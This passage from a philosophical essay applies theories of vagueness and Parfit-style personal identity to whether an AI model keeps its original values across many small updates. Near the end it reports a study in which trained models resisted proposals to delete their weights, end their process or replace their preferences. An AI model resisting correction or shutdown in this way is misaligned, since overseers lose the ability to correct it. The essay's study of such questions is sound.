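Since nobody can locate the boundary, a developer who wants to avoid crossing it has to stop early. How early depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If releasing a version without the original values is c times as bad as refusing one that still has them, the developer should release a version only if the probability that it has lost them is below 1/(1 + c). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%, which the chain reaches at M12. If a wrong release is three times as bad, the limit is 25%, reached at M10. If it is more than seven times as bad, even M9 is too risky and the last release should be M8.

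| Last version released | Chance that it lacks the original values | Average number of acceptable versions refused | Average number of unacceptable versions released |
|---|---|---|---|
| M8 | 0% | 3.5 | 0 |
| M10 | 25% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| M12 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| M15 | 87.5% | 0 | 3.5 |

Stopping at M8 therefore means giving up, on average, three or four updates that would have kept the original values. Some of them may matter a great deal, such as a fix for a security fault. But the developer may be able to rework a refused version so that it keeps the fix and restores some candour.

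The developer doesn't need to subtract a two-version margin from M8 as well. If the judges really know that M8 has the original values, M10 has them too, so stopping at M8 already leaves room for error. Test error, however, does require an extra allowance. If a test could understate the gap by 3 points, the developer should stop at a measured gap of 5 points, which in the invented chain means refusing three more updates.

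Epistemicism gives little reason to treat crossing the boundary as the thing to avoid, as these calculations do. If the boundary falls after M12 only because of how people happen to use a phrase, M13 is hardly more dangerous than M12, and both are noticeably less candid than M0. The exact boundary matters when something depends on the words themselves, such as a contract that promises customers a model with its original values. For harm to users, the size of the gap from M0 is a better guide, and developers can weigh the harm of each further point without knowing where the boundary lies.

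## Treating the boundary as unsettled

Supervaluationism holds that usage leaves the boundary of a vague term unsettled, and it keeps most of classical logic. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gave the standard account, and Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) defends a version of it. Fine describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. The rules for a vague term settle some cases and leave others open, and speakers can decide an open case either way without contradicting the rules.

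### Truth on every precisification

A precisification is a permissible way of making a vague term exact. According to supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false. In the invented chain, each precisification of "has the original values" sets an exact maximum gap from M0. The judges accept gaps of up to 8 points and reject gaps of 16 or more, so the permitted maximums are the whole numbers from 8 to 15.

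| Statement | Limits on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M8 has the original values | All eight | True |
| M9 has the original values | 9 to 15 | Neither |
| M15 has the original values | 15 only | Neither |
| M16 has the original values | None | False |
| M12 either has the original values or lacks them | All eight | True |
| M13 has the original values but M12 lacks them | None | False |
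| The update that produced M13 was the first to lose them | 12 only | Neither |
| Some update was the first to lose them | All eight | True |
| Whenever a version has them, the next one does too | None | False |

The verdict on a compound statement doesn't depend only on the verdicts on its parts. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also borderline small, so "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are each neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words exact lets both apply. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because some ways of making the words exact let both apply and others don't. Fine calls such links between borderline statements penumbral connections. One of them makes it false that M13 has the original values while M12 lacks them, although both versions are borderline.

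Each limit makes exactly one of the forty sorites conditionals false. A limit of 12, for example, makes "if M12 has the original values, so does M13" false, and the other seven limits make it true. Eight conditionals are therefore neither true nor false, and the other 32 are true. None of the conditionals is false, but they cannot all be true together. The sorites argument is valid, but it fails because eight of its premises are not true.

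The tolerance principle is false for the same reason, although it has no definite counterexample. Fine suggests two reasons why people accept it anyway. One is that any particular boundary looks arbitrary, though this can happen without vagueness, since it is just as tempting to say that if some number of straws doesn't break a camel's back, one more won't. The other is that the pair of consecutive versions for which the principle fails changes from one precisification to the next, so people who look for a single pair that fails on all of them won't find one. Keefe adds that people may confuse the principle with similar statements that are true, such as the statement that if a version definitely has the original values, the next one does not definitely lack them.

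### Settling a borderline case by decision

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, concludes from this account that people should generally reason from a premise only if it is true on every precisification. That rules out the tolerance principle as a premise but allows its reverse, that whenever a version has the original values, so does the one before it. The reverse is true on all eight limits because the score falls steadily. A reviewer who has established that M8 has the original values can therefore infer the same of M0 to M7.

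Speakers sometimes assert a borderline statement to have it treated as true. Keefe represents this as narrowing the set of precisifications for that context. If a developer decides that M12 counts as having the original values, only the limits from 12 to 15 remain. M9 to M12 then have the original values, M13 to M15 are unsettled, and M16 still lacks them. A later decision to accept M15 would leave only the limit of 15. No decision could include M16 without changing what "having the original values" means.

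Even seven lenient decisions of this kind in a row can't lead to M40. Each decision also applies only in its own context. A developer's decision to accept M12 for an internal trial doesn't settle whether M12 satisfies a promise to customers.

### Several measures and weightings

Judging a model's values usually involves more than one score, so a precisification must specify which kinds of behaviour count, how to measure and weight them, and how large a total change is acceptable. Suppose a developer tracks two values, candour and accepting an operator's instruction to stop. Informed judges think candour should have between 30% and 70% of the weight, and they accept any whole-number limit from 8 to 15 points on the weighted fall. They also agree that a gain counts as no change and that a fall of more than 15 points in either value is a loss of the original values.

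If c is the fall in candour, s the fall in accepting a stop, and w the weight on candour, the weighted fall is

$$G = w\,c + (1 - w)\,s$$

For a given version, G changes linearly with w, so calculating it at 30% and 70% gives its full range. The verdict is settled in the version's favour if neither value has fallen by more than 15 points and G is never above 8, and against it if either value has fallen by more than 15 points. All other cases are unsettled, because two falls of 15 points or less can't average more than 15.

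| Version | Fall in candour | Fall in accepting a stop | Range of G | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 4 | 4.6 to 5.4 | Settled: preserved |
| Q | 14 | 2 | 5.6 to 10.4 | Unsettled |
| R | 12 | 11 | 11.3 to 11.7 | Unsettled |
| S | 20 | 0 | 6 to 14 | Settled: lost |

Q and R are both unsettled, but they depend on different conditions. Q counts as preserved if the limit is at least 11 points or candour has no more than half the weight. On some other combinations, such as a limit of 9 points with 70% of the weight on candour, it counts as lost. R counts as preserved if the limit is at least 12 points and as lost if it is lower, whatever the weighting. A reviewer should report these conditions rather than just "unsettled", so that the developer knows which decision would settle each case and doesn't try to settle R by debating the importance of candour.

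The report should also distinguish unsettled verdicts from uncertain measurements. If the test could understate each fall by 3 points, P's weighted fall could be as high as 8.4, so its favourable verdict is not yet secure. More testing could secure it, but would not settle the verdict on Q.

### How a bad set of precisifications misleads

A set with too few precisifications can make a controversial verdict look unanimous. If the developer allows only limits from 13 to 15 points in the original chain, every limit counts M9 to M13 as preserving the original values. The problem is worse in the earlier case, where a 40-point gain in accepting a stop cancelled a 40-point fall in candour. All eight limits would count the original values as preserved, but their agreement means little because they rely on the same bad average.

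Allowing too many precisifications makes the method useless. Adding limits of 2 and 40 points would make every version from M3 to M40 unsettled, including versions that all the judges can classify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Hitchcock overruled clear cases in this way when he mused that all actors are children. He was taking liberties with the word "child", not making it exact. A developer who says that M40 has the original values is taking a similar liberty.

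*Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* (2011) explains that precisifications must also respect connections of meaning between expressions. In this example, a reasonable connection is that if one version has the original values, so does any version that has fallen less in both. A developer could break this rule by giving candour 70% of the weight for one version and 30% for another. With a limit of 8 points, the first version would fail if it had dropped 12 points in candour and 2 in the other value, a weighted fall of 9. The second would pass with drops of 13 and 3, a weighted fall of 6. Each precisification therefore has to apply the same weights to every version.

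Clear cases and connections of this kind still leave room for choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people can't check precisifications for truth, so they judge them by simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness. Someone who wants a release to go ahead can easily prefer the standards that allow it. The judges should therefore agree on the set of precisifications before they see the new version's scores.

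### A true "some" with no true instance

On this account, it is true that some update was the first to lose the original values, but it is not true of any particular update that it was the first. This sounds wrong, because if some bulb in a string of lights has failed, one can in principle point to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervaluationists accept the same counterintuitive "some" statement as epistemicists but deny that there is a sharp boundary. They reply that a sharp boundary would require it to be true of a particular update that it was the first.

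Fine compares vagueness with ambiguity to show how this is possible. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish, and somebody says "John went to the bank or he did not". The whole statement is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a place that keeps money, but each half is true on only one of those meanings. Fine admits that the comparison has limits. He likens an ambiguous sentence to several superimposed pictures, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes on how to complete it.

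Keefe accepts the oddity because, in her view, the theory does better overall than its rivals. The result seems right for an incident report. Its writer can say that the original values were lost somewhere between M8 and M16, but shouldn't blame one update, because all eight in that stretch lowered the score equally.

Another drawback of the theory is that a rule of ordinary logic fails when people reason about what is settled. The rule is that a person who can derive one statement from another may assert "if the first, then the second". Under the theory, if it is true that M12 has the original values, it follows that this is settled. But the statement "if M12 has the original values, it is settled that it does" is not true, because M12 has them on a limit of 12 but not on stricter limits, so the matter is not settled.

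Keefe offers weaker rules instead, but Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, objects that one can't even prove "if p, then p" with them. That statement is still true on every precisification, so the problem is in the rules of proof. A reviewer with eight limits can avoid this problem by checking each statement against all eight.

### Whether the limits are themselves exact

Like the strict-tolerant logic, this account replaces one sharp boundary with two, here after M8 and after M15. If those boundaries are also unclear, the term has higher-order vagueness. Fine deals with this by allowing different permissible sets of precisifications, then different sets of those sets, and so on.

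Suppose it is unclear whether the permitted limits run from 9 to 14, from 8 to 15, or from 7 to 16.

| Versions | Limits 9 to 14 | Limits 8 to 15 | Limits 7 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 to M7 | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| M8 | Preserved | Preserved | Unsettled |
| M9 | Preserved | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| M10 to M14 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| M15 | Lost | Unsettled | Unsettled |
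| M16 | Lost | Lost | Unsettled |
| M17 to M40 | Lost | Lost | Lost |

M10 to M14 are clearly borderline, but it is unsettled whether M8, M9, M15 and M16 are borderline. The table still has exact edges, after M7 and before M17. A third level could blur those edges but would create new ones. Fine saw no natural place to stop, though he thought we have no intuitions beyond the second or third level.

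Keefe answers that "admissible", the word that determines which precisifications count, is itself vague, so there is no unique, precise set of them. Weatherson replies that every way of making "admissible" exact yields one such set, so by Keefe's own standard it is true that there is one. Keefe could say, as she does about the updates, that there is one such set but it is not true of any particular set that it is the one. That is consistent, though anyone who disliked this answer about the updates will probably dislike it here too.

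Others reject the demand for further levels. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that higher-order vagueness is an illusion that comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. If he is right, a theory doesn't need to account for it.

A reviewer does not have to settle this dispute. If wrongly approving a version would have serious consequences, she can treat M7 as the last clearly acceptable one. She can defend the 7-point limit as a cautious policy without claiming that usage determines it.

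### Fara's argument about gaps

A more technical objection concerns how supervaluationists explain why no boundary is visible. They say borderline cases always separate the versions that definitely have the original values from those that definitely lack them, where "definitely" means "on every precisification". Fara (2003) calls this a gap principle in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*. The boundary of "definitely has the original values" is just as hard to see, so it seems to need its own gap principle, as does the boundary of "definitely definitely has them", and so on.

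Fara argues that a finite series can't satisfy all these principles if "definitely p" always follows from "p". Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara’s argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, sets out the steps. For the invented chain they are:

1. M40 lacks the original values, so it definitely lacks them.
2. By the gap principle, M39 does not definitely have them. It follows that M39 definitely does not definitely have them.
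3. By the gap principle for "definitely has", M38 does not definitely definitely have them.
4. After forty moves of this kind, it is false that M0 has them with forty "definitely"s in front.
5. But M0 does have them, and applying the rule forty times adds those forty "definitely"s, which is a contradiction.

Each of the forty moves requires a new version between M0 and M40, but there are only 39.

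Cobreros replies by rejecting the rule that "definitely p" follows from "p". He lets the admissible precisifications depend on which precisification one starts from. A statement is true from a given starting point if it is true on every precisification admissible from there. Suppose that the admissible limits are those within one point of the starting limit. From 10, the admissible limits are 9, 10 and 11, and M9 has the original values on all three. From 9, a limit of 8 is also admissible, and on that limit M9 lacks them. So from 10, it is true that M9 has the original values but not true that it definitely does.

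Without the rule, Fara's argument stops partway through step 2. Cobreros also constructs a series of four cases in which the first has the property beyond any doubt, the last lacks it, and all the gap principles the argument needs are true. One of these principles fails on a precisification two steps from the starting point, so the principles are true without being definitely true at every level. This fits his general view that a borderline case need not be definitely borderline.

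He adds that disagreement over whether a word applies is often better evidence of a borderline case than agreement that the case is borderline. If three reviewers approve M9 and two reject it, the split is a reason to record M9 as unsettled, even if each reviewer finds the case clear.

The argument doesn't affect epistemicism in the same way. Fara points out that "definitely" can also mean "it is known that". On that reading, the rule would let someone infer "it is known that p" from "p", and epistemicists reject that inference for borderline cases.

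### Degrees of truth

Supervaluationism gives M9 and M15 the same verdict, although M9 has the original values on seven of the eight limits and M15 on only one. Degree theories reflect this difference. Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, gives each statement a "verity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close it is to being clearly true. If we picture verity as the share of precisifications on which a statement is true, "has the original values" has a verity of 0.875 for M9, 0.5 for M12 and 0.125 for M15. These verities equal the earlier probabilities and follow the same rules, but they don't measure ignorance of a hidden boundary.

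If v stands for verity, a valid argument with premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C obeys

$$1 - v(C) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - v(P_i)\big)$$

The conclusion's shortfall from clear truth can therefore be no greater than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Suppose each sorites conditional means "it is not the case that this version has the original values and the next one lacks them". Then 32 conditionals have a verity of 1, and the other eight have a verity of 0.875. The eight shortfalls of 0.125 add up to 1, so the conclusion about M40 can have a verity of 0. Short arguments are still fairly reliable, since three steps from M8 can lower the verity to 0.625 at worst, which is the verity for M11.

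Simpler theories calculate the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts alone. Many give "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, so "M12 has the original values and M11 lacks them" would get 0.375, although it is plainly false. Edgington multiplies the verity of the first part by the verity the second would have if the first were definitely true. If M12 definitely had the original values, M11 would too, so the second part would have verity 0 and the whole statement gets 0.

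The simpler theories also have difficulty defining a valid argument. Under one popular definition, the conclusion of a valid argument is never less true than its least true premise. On the usual scheme, if A has a degree of truth of 0.5 and B has 0.2, then "if A then B" has 0.7. Modus ponens infers B from A and "if A then B", so here its conclusion is less true than either premise, which makes it invalid under this definition. Edgington complains that this leaves people unable to infer anything from vague premises.

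Keefe's main objection to Edgington's theory concerns the tolerance principle, "whenever a version has the original values, the next one does too." Edgington's explanation is that each conditional seems true because it is nearly true. But the principle seems just as convincing, and its verity is 0. Edgington regards the individual conditionals as more basic than the principle. Keefe answers that people haven't considered most of the conditionals one by one, and accept each of them because they already believe that so small a difference can't matter. Keefe's account fits release reviewers well, since they are more likely to have a general rule about one-point falls than forty separate opinions.

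Degrees also suggest more precision than there is. Keefe argues, in Weatherson's summary, that if there is no fact about whether a borderline statement is true, there is also no fact about whether it is true to degree 0.314. Shares of precisifications depend on which ones someone lists. Adding four more limits between 8 and 9 points would reduce M12's share from four in eight to four in twelve, although M12 would still be unsettled. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't say what verities might derive from. They propose deriving them from how our concepts relate to one another, which might give the numbers a better basis than a count of limits.

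Degrees are even harder to assign when several values matter. Fine doubts that degrees make much sense for words with several dimensions, such as "chair" and "game". Q fell by 14 points in candour and 2 in accepting a stop, while another version, T, fell by 4 and 12. If candour has 30% of the weight, Q is closer to M0, with a weighted fall of 5.6 points to T's 9.6. If candour has 70%, T is closer, with a fall of 6.4 points to Q's 10.4. Giving each version a single degree would produce a ranking, or a tie, that the permitted weightings don't support. A reviewer can still state the share of precisifications on which a version passes, as long as she says how she chose and counted them.

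### Unsettled or merely unknown

Supervaluationism and epistemicism support the same action in many release decisions. Under either view, the developer can describe M8 as having the original values, but not M16, and a reviewer cannot rely on the tolerance principle. Both views also give a reason to stop at M8 if a wrong release would be much worse than a needless refusal. An epistemicist would say that the next version may already have crossed the boundary, while a supervaluationist would say that it is no longer true that the version has the original values.

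The theories differ over what a decision about M9 to M15 does. If a developer sets the limit at 12 points, an epistemicist will say that the limit probably misses the existing boundary, though it may still be a useful rule. A supervaluationist will say that the developer has filled a gap in the meaning and made no mistake. If two reviewers disagree about M12, epistemicism implies that one of them is wrong, while supervaluationism implies that neither reviewer's claim is true or false.

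They also lead to different ways of weighing risk. The earlier stopping rule relied on the probability that a version had crossed a hidden boundary. If the boundary is unsettled, there is no hidden boundary to cross, so the developer can't use that probability and has to choose a limit within the permitted range by weighing harms and benefits directly.

The difference matters most for a contract that promises "a model with its original values". If the supplier delivers M12, epistemicism implies that it has either kept or broken the promise, although nobody can know which. According to supervaluationism, neither claim is true until the parties or a court define the phrase more precisely. Supervaluationism seems more believable here, because the parties never chose a limit. They could avoid the problem by writing a limit, a test and a reference version into the contract.

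## Choosing between direct comparison and an unbroken chain

A supplier who promises "a model with its original values" could mean that every later version will stay close to M0, or only that each version will stay close to the one it replaces. In the invented chain, M40 satisfies only the second meaning. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people, who may have little in common with their childhood selves even though they never changed much from one day to the next.

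### Reid's officer

John Locke held that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if he is conscious of having done what that earlier person did. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected with a story, which Pomona College's *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* (2010) reproduces. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, the boy captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. Late in life, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

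By Locke's test, the officer is the same person as the boy, and the general is the same person as the officer. Identity is transitive, so the general must also be the same person as the boy. But the general doesn't remember the flogging, so by the same test he is not. Gustafsson points out in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that George Berkeley had published a more abstract case with this structure about fifty years earlier. M0, M8 and M16 also have this structure if values up to 8 points apart count as the same.

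Reid's story shows that direct memory can't be what makes someone the same person. The usual repair replaces direct memory with a chain of memories. As the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) explains, if he can't remember some earlier day, he has no connections of memory to himself on that day. He may still have continuity of memory with himself on that day if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. The general has this kind of continuity with the boy.

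### Parfit's two relations

Parfit refined these ideas in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which gives three definitions:

- Connectedness is the holding of particular direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between making a plan and recalling it when acting on it.
- Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
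- Continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A lasting belief, desire or character trait also provides a direct connection, and these are the connections that matter for values. Connectedness comes in degrees, and even strong connectedness is not transitive. Continuity is transitive, however, because two chains that share an end make one longer chain.

Direct comparison and an unbroken chain can give very different results. Suppose a system has 100 relevant tendencies, and each update replaces ten of them at random. Neighbouring versions always share 90, so every link is strong if a strong link requires at least half the tendencies to be shared. On average, the system keeps 53% of M0's tendencies after six updates, 48% after seven, and between 1% and 2% after forty. M40 is therefore continuous with M0 even though they share almost none of these tendencies.

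Anthony Brueckner questioned the figure of one half, and Gustafsson agrees that it is hard to see why this number should be special. He adds that a threshold may suit personal identity, which is all or nothing, but is less suited to what matters in survival, which should allow for degrees. The same complaint applies to any margin a developer sets for the stepwise check.

Parfit's criterion of personal identity also requires the continuity to have the right kind of cause and not to branch. The branching condition is needed because two people who each received half of someone's brain could both be continuous with the original person, but they can't both be identical to him.

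### Why Parfit gave more weight to connectedness

Parfit argued that people have reason for special concern about their own future because of connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause, rather than identity. He thought connectedness was the more important of the two. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) summarizes his brief argument for this. If only continuity mattered, people should not be troubled by the prospect of soon losing all memory of their past lives, but most would mind a great deal. Most people also want their lives to have some overall unity, which constantly changing desires would destroy, and want to keep certain parts of their character.

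Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, compares continuity to being a relative and connectedness to being a close relative. In one sense of "relative", the relatives of my relatives are always my relatives. Since all animals share ancestors, the birds outside Parfit's window are in that sense as much his relatives as his own children are. This is true but superficial. Someone who leaves more money to his children than to his cousins can reasonably say that his children are closer relatives, and the birds have no claim at all.

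Parfit then applies the general principle that people can rationally give a relation less weight where it is weaker. A person may therefore care less about the distant future because less of what they are now will survive into it. The discount is for weaker connections, not for time itself. Parfit expects it to make little difference over five days and perhaps none over five years, but it could matter over fifty.

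### Critics of both relations

Steuwer thinks Parfit's argument confuses two questions, whether people want their psychology to change and whether they would stop caring about themselves if it did. Until the final stage of Alzheimer's disease, for example, a patient is continuous with the person she was before the illness, but only weakly connected with her. Most people dread becoming such a patient, but if they learned that someone would torture them in the future, they would be just as horrified whether they expected to have Alzheimer's by then or to stay well. Similarly, parents hope their children will be happy and successful, but don't stop loving them if things turn out badly. Steuwer also observes that very strong connectedness would mean a static life, and people want to develop.

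David Brink has suggested that continuity can come in degrees, with stronger links making a life more continuous. Steuwer replies that in the most workable version of this idea, the weakest link would determine the degree of continuity. St Paul, who gave up persecuting Christians after a single experience on the road to Damascus, would then count as less continuous than someone who drifted erratically from one way of life to another, provided that none of her changes was as sharp as his. The result is even stranger in an update chain, where a model that lost 5 points in one update and never changed again would be less continuous with M0 than one that lost a point in each of forty updates.

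Gustafsson uses Parfit's sleeping pill case to question whether any purely psychological continuity is what matters. Someone who takes the pill stays awake for an hour but later remembers nothing of the second half-hour. If only memories count, no forward chain leads from the person awake near the end of that hour to the person who wakes the next day. An account that accepts only forward chains therefore implies that falling asleep is as bad for that person as dying, which is hard to believe.

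One could instead let the chain run back to before the lost half-hour and then forward again. But then the two people with half a brain each would also be continuous with each other, through the original person, and each would have reason for special concern about the other's future. Gustafsson finds that implausible too, and concludes that the connections must also depend on the continued existence of a brain.

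Others have denied that either relation is what matters. Reid and Joseph Butler, and later Richard Swinburne, thought that personal identity was a further fact beyond memory, character and the body. Swinburne wrote that mere continuity surely had no value in itself. Parfit replied that the continuities may look trivial compared with such a fact, and still be supremely important if no such fact exists.

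### From survival to values

The dispute with Swinburne doesn't apply to update chains. If a system's values are its lasting tendencies, as far as tests can show them, then if we knew how M0 and M40 would do on every test, there would be no further fact to find, except perhaps the hidden boundary that epistemicists believe in. Parfit similarly says that once we know how far a country's people, territory and institutions have continued, nothing is left to discover about whether it is still the same nation.

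Other parts of Parfit's discussion need changing before it can be applied to an update chain. He asked what gives a person reason to care about his own future, whereas here reviewers, customers and the public want to know whether they can still rely on the system. Memory matters much less to them, and the right kind of cause may not matter either. If a developer trained a model from scratch to behave exactly as M0 did, it would have no causal links with M0's tendencies, but customers who liked M0 would have no reason to complain. Steuwer's point about torture doesn't apply here, because customers don't owe M40 the loyalty that people owe themselves or their children.

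The direction of the updates also matters less for values than for survival. Suppose a developer withdraws M1, restores M0 and makes a different update from it, roughly as OpenAI did when it restored an earlier GPT-4o. No forward chain leads from M1 to the new version, but if both are within two points of M0, they are within four points of each other, whichever came first.

The distinction between connectedness, which is direct and comes in degrees, and continuity, which is indirect and needs only a chain, does carry over. Two versions are strongly connected in their values if they are close enough when compared directly, and they are continuous if an unbroken chain of strongly connected versions links them. A stepwise check tests for continuity, and a direct comparison with M0 tests for connectedness.

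### The case for staying connected to M0

Suppose someone approved M0 because it told users unwelcome truths in 95% of cases. That reason applies almost as well to M5 but hardly at all to M40, and the history of the updates can't replace it. If M40 gives a user an evasive answer about her bad business plan, it doesn't help her that the model became evasive slowly.

Parfit's point about relatives applies here. M40 is a descendant of M0, and a developer may truthfully advertise it as one. But customers who hear "descended from the version you trusted" may take it to mean "like the version you trusted", just as a distant cousin might hope that a will mentioning "relatives" treats them all equally.

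His discount also suggests that trust can decline gradually. A customer can rely on M4 slightly less than on M0, and on M12 much less. Her trust should fall as the system loses the tendencies she relied on, not with the number of releases or the time since she first approved it. She could trust a version released three years after M0 as much as M0 if it really had the same tendencies, but not a version released the next day that was 20 points less candid.

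### The case for continuity with good reasons

But M0 may have had faults. Suppose it accepted an operator's instruction to stop in only 55% of tests, and forty updates raised the figure to 95%. A direct comparison with M0 would show a 40-point gap, as large as the fall in candour. A rule that every version must stay close to M0 would forbid this improvement as well as the fall in candour. We don't judge people by such a rule. If a woman was callous at twenty and considerate by fifty, hardly anyone would wish she had stayed more connected with her earlier self.

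Continuity allows both the repair and the damage, since both series of updates are unbroken. Anyone who defends continuity as a standard for values therefore needs a further condition, and the natural one is that the developer made each update for a good reason.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a version of this condition for future AI systems that can modify themselves. Such a system would need a memory that carries its beliefs, intentions and dispositions forward. She thinks current models have this only within a conversation. The system would also need a "Personality Frame", a stable core of reasoning abilities, preferences and higher-order goals. On her account, a change to the system's character is free if it comes from within the system and fits this frame, but not if programmers impose it.

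Sekatskaya asks when a change is free, which is a different question from whether it is right. By her test, a system does not change freely when a developer corrects a dangerous fault from outside, though the correction may be entirely justified. A system could also change freely in a direction its users have good reason to reject. The frame is more useful here as a fixed point. Superficial tendencies may change as long as the core remains, which in effect requires continuity for some tendencies and connectedness for others. But Sekatskaya allows that even the core may change slowly, and if each change has to fit only the core as it is at the time, the core can drift as far as anything else.

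The same difficulty arises even when there is a good reason for each change. For example, an early update might soften harsh wording because people take criticism better when it is polite. A later one might leave out minor criticisms so that the main ones stand out. Another might have the model wait for users to ask before it mentions serious risks, because some had complained of being lectured. Each reason is reasonable, but by the end the model seldom tells anyone that a plan will fail. Developers who judge each change only against the current version never have to consider how much candor the model has lost overall.

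A series of improvements can fail to be an improvement overall when each version counts as better only by the standards that led to the previous one. This could not happen if "better" meant "higher on one fixed scale". A defender of continuity should therefore ask whether someone who held the original standards, and who knew the total change and all the reasons for it, would accept the result. That person would probably accept the system's greater readiness to stop when instructed, but probably not its fall in candour. Answering the question requires a record of why people approved M0, so this defence of continuity also depends on looking back to the start, though it compares M40 with the purposes behind M0 rather than with M0's scores.

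Corrections also tend to have a target. A developer who wants to raise acceptance from 55% to 95% can name that endpoint in advance and treat any movement past it as a new question. A series of forty small losses of candour has no such endpoint. A reviewer can therefore take a stated target as some evidence that a series was a correction, though a developer could always write the target down afterwards.

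The developer can apply the two standards to different values in the same chain, so they conflict less than they seem to. For example, it can require later versions to stay close to M0 in candour while allowing a planned improvement in accepting an instruction to stop. The standards still conflict when people come to think that they approved the wrong thing, for instance that M0's candour was cruel to grieving users. Keeping later versions close to M0 would then preserve a mistake. It is more honest to change the standard openly than to let a series of small approvals change it unannounced.

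### Criteria for AI systems

Recent papers on AI systems differ on what has to stay the same. Some directly compare a system at two moments, and others rely on a lineage or on a pattern that persists while the underlying models change.

Ferrario's rule that a retrained system must keep its function, requirements and level of trustworthiness compares the system directly at two times, and its formula sets no condition on what happened in between. One of his examples suggests a stricter view. A bug makes a fitness app less trustworthy, and engineers restore the original level with a more advanced model. By the formula, the repaired app is the same system as the original, but Ferrario says that the original did not persist.

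Under the rule, a system that rises from the middle level to the top becomes a different system, just as it would if it fell. In another example, a company adapts a conversational assistant for a country with stricter laws and adds a new requirement on user safety. The chief executive calls the result another version of the same system, while the engineers say there are now two systems. Under Ferrario's rule, the engineers are right. The rule is sensible for certificates, which ought to lapse when the requirements change, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a change of values was right.

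*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) applies Parfit's distinction to characters, the person-like figures that language models simulate. Jonathan Birch had argued that a lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion, because computers in several data centres may each handle a different step. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the models, so it can be psychologically continuous even if several models take part. They rely on Daniel Dennett's test, by which a character has mental states if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions of what happens next. They claim only that their position is plausible.

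A footnote leaves open whether preserving this continuity requires exact functional duplicates or only "sufficiently similar" models, such as a large model and a smaller one distilled from it. If similar models are enough, a long series of substitutions could go wrong in the same way as a long series of updates. Dennett's test suggests a safeguard of checking whether a description of the original still predicts the latest version's behavior. The description "tells users unwelcome truths" predicts M0's answers correctly in 95% of test cases and M40's in 55%.

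A further problem arises if updates can alter the test of sameness itself. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, represents an update and the marking of differences within a system as mathematical operations, U and D. The update preserves those differences if U and D give the same result in either order. If the order matters, Perrier proves that a self-description built from the differences will also be affected, unless the effects cancel out. Identity then holds only relative to something that the update leaves unchanged. The result is purely formal and is not evidence of how any existing system behaves. It does support keeping M0's records and the scoring method where neither the model nor the training process can change them, especially if the model helps to write or grade its own tests.

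The choice of criterion can also influence how a model responds to updates. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, with 1,200 dialogues for each of five answers. The dialogues excluded statements of preferences, intentions or value judgements. Hao and Ho then proposed permanently ending one feature of the model's deployment and counted how often the model rejected the proposal. The table shows how much more often models rejected the proposal that would end what they had learned to call "I".

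| What "I" refers to | Proposed change | Rise in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Replace the weights and delete every copy | 45 |
| The running process | End the process and start another | 52 |
| The whole model family | Retire the series and delete its other members | 27 |
| The goal | Replace the goal | 8 |
| The preferences | Replace the preferences | 24 |

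The family criterion is closest to continuity, because it counts every successor in the lineage as the same self. Models trained on this criterion rejected each of the other four changes 17 to 35 points less often than untrained models. A model that describes itself as a lineage may therefore be easier to correct than one that describes itself as a set of preferences, though presumably it is also easier to corrupt. When models controlled a successor, they also tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

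These were choices between written options in hypothetical situations, so they are limited evidence about what a deployed model would do. The proposals also replaced everything at once. Under Hao and Ho's preference criterion, a system with different preferences is a different individual, but the criterion sets no threshold for how different they have to be. Offering the same models forty small changes of preference in a row would show whether they gradually accept a change that they reject when it is made in one step.

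### Lewis's Methuselah

David Lewis tried to keep direct connections without giving up identity. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he considers Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. As Methuselah ages, new memories displace old ones until he has hardly any connection with his early centuries. But the change is so gradual that no birthday seems to be when one person stops and another begins.

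Lewis treats a person as a series of stages. Every stage in the series must be directly related to every other, and the series must include every stage that is related to all of them. Suppose the relation holds between stages up to 100 years apart. Methuselah then consists of many overlapping persons, each lasting 100 years. His stage at age 250 belongs to the person who lasts from 150 to 250, the one who lasts from 250 to 350, and all those that start in between. In everyday speech we would still count one man in the room, because these persons share their present stage.

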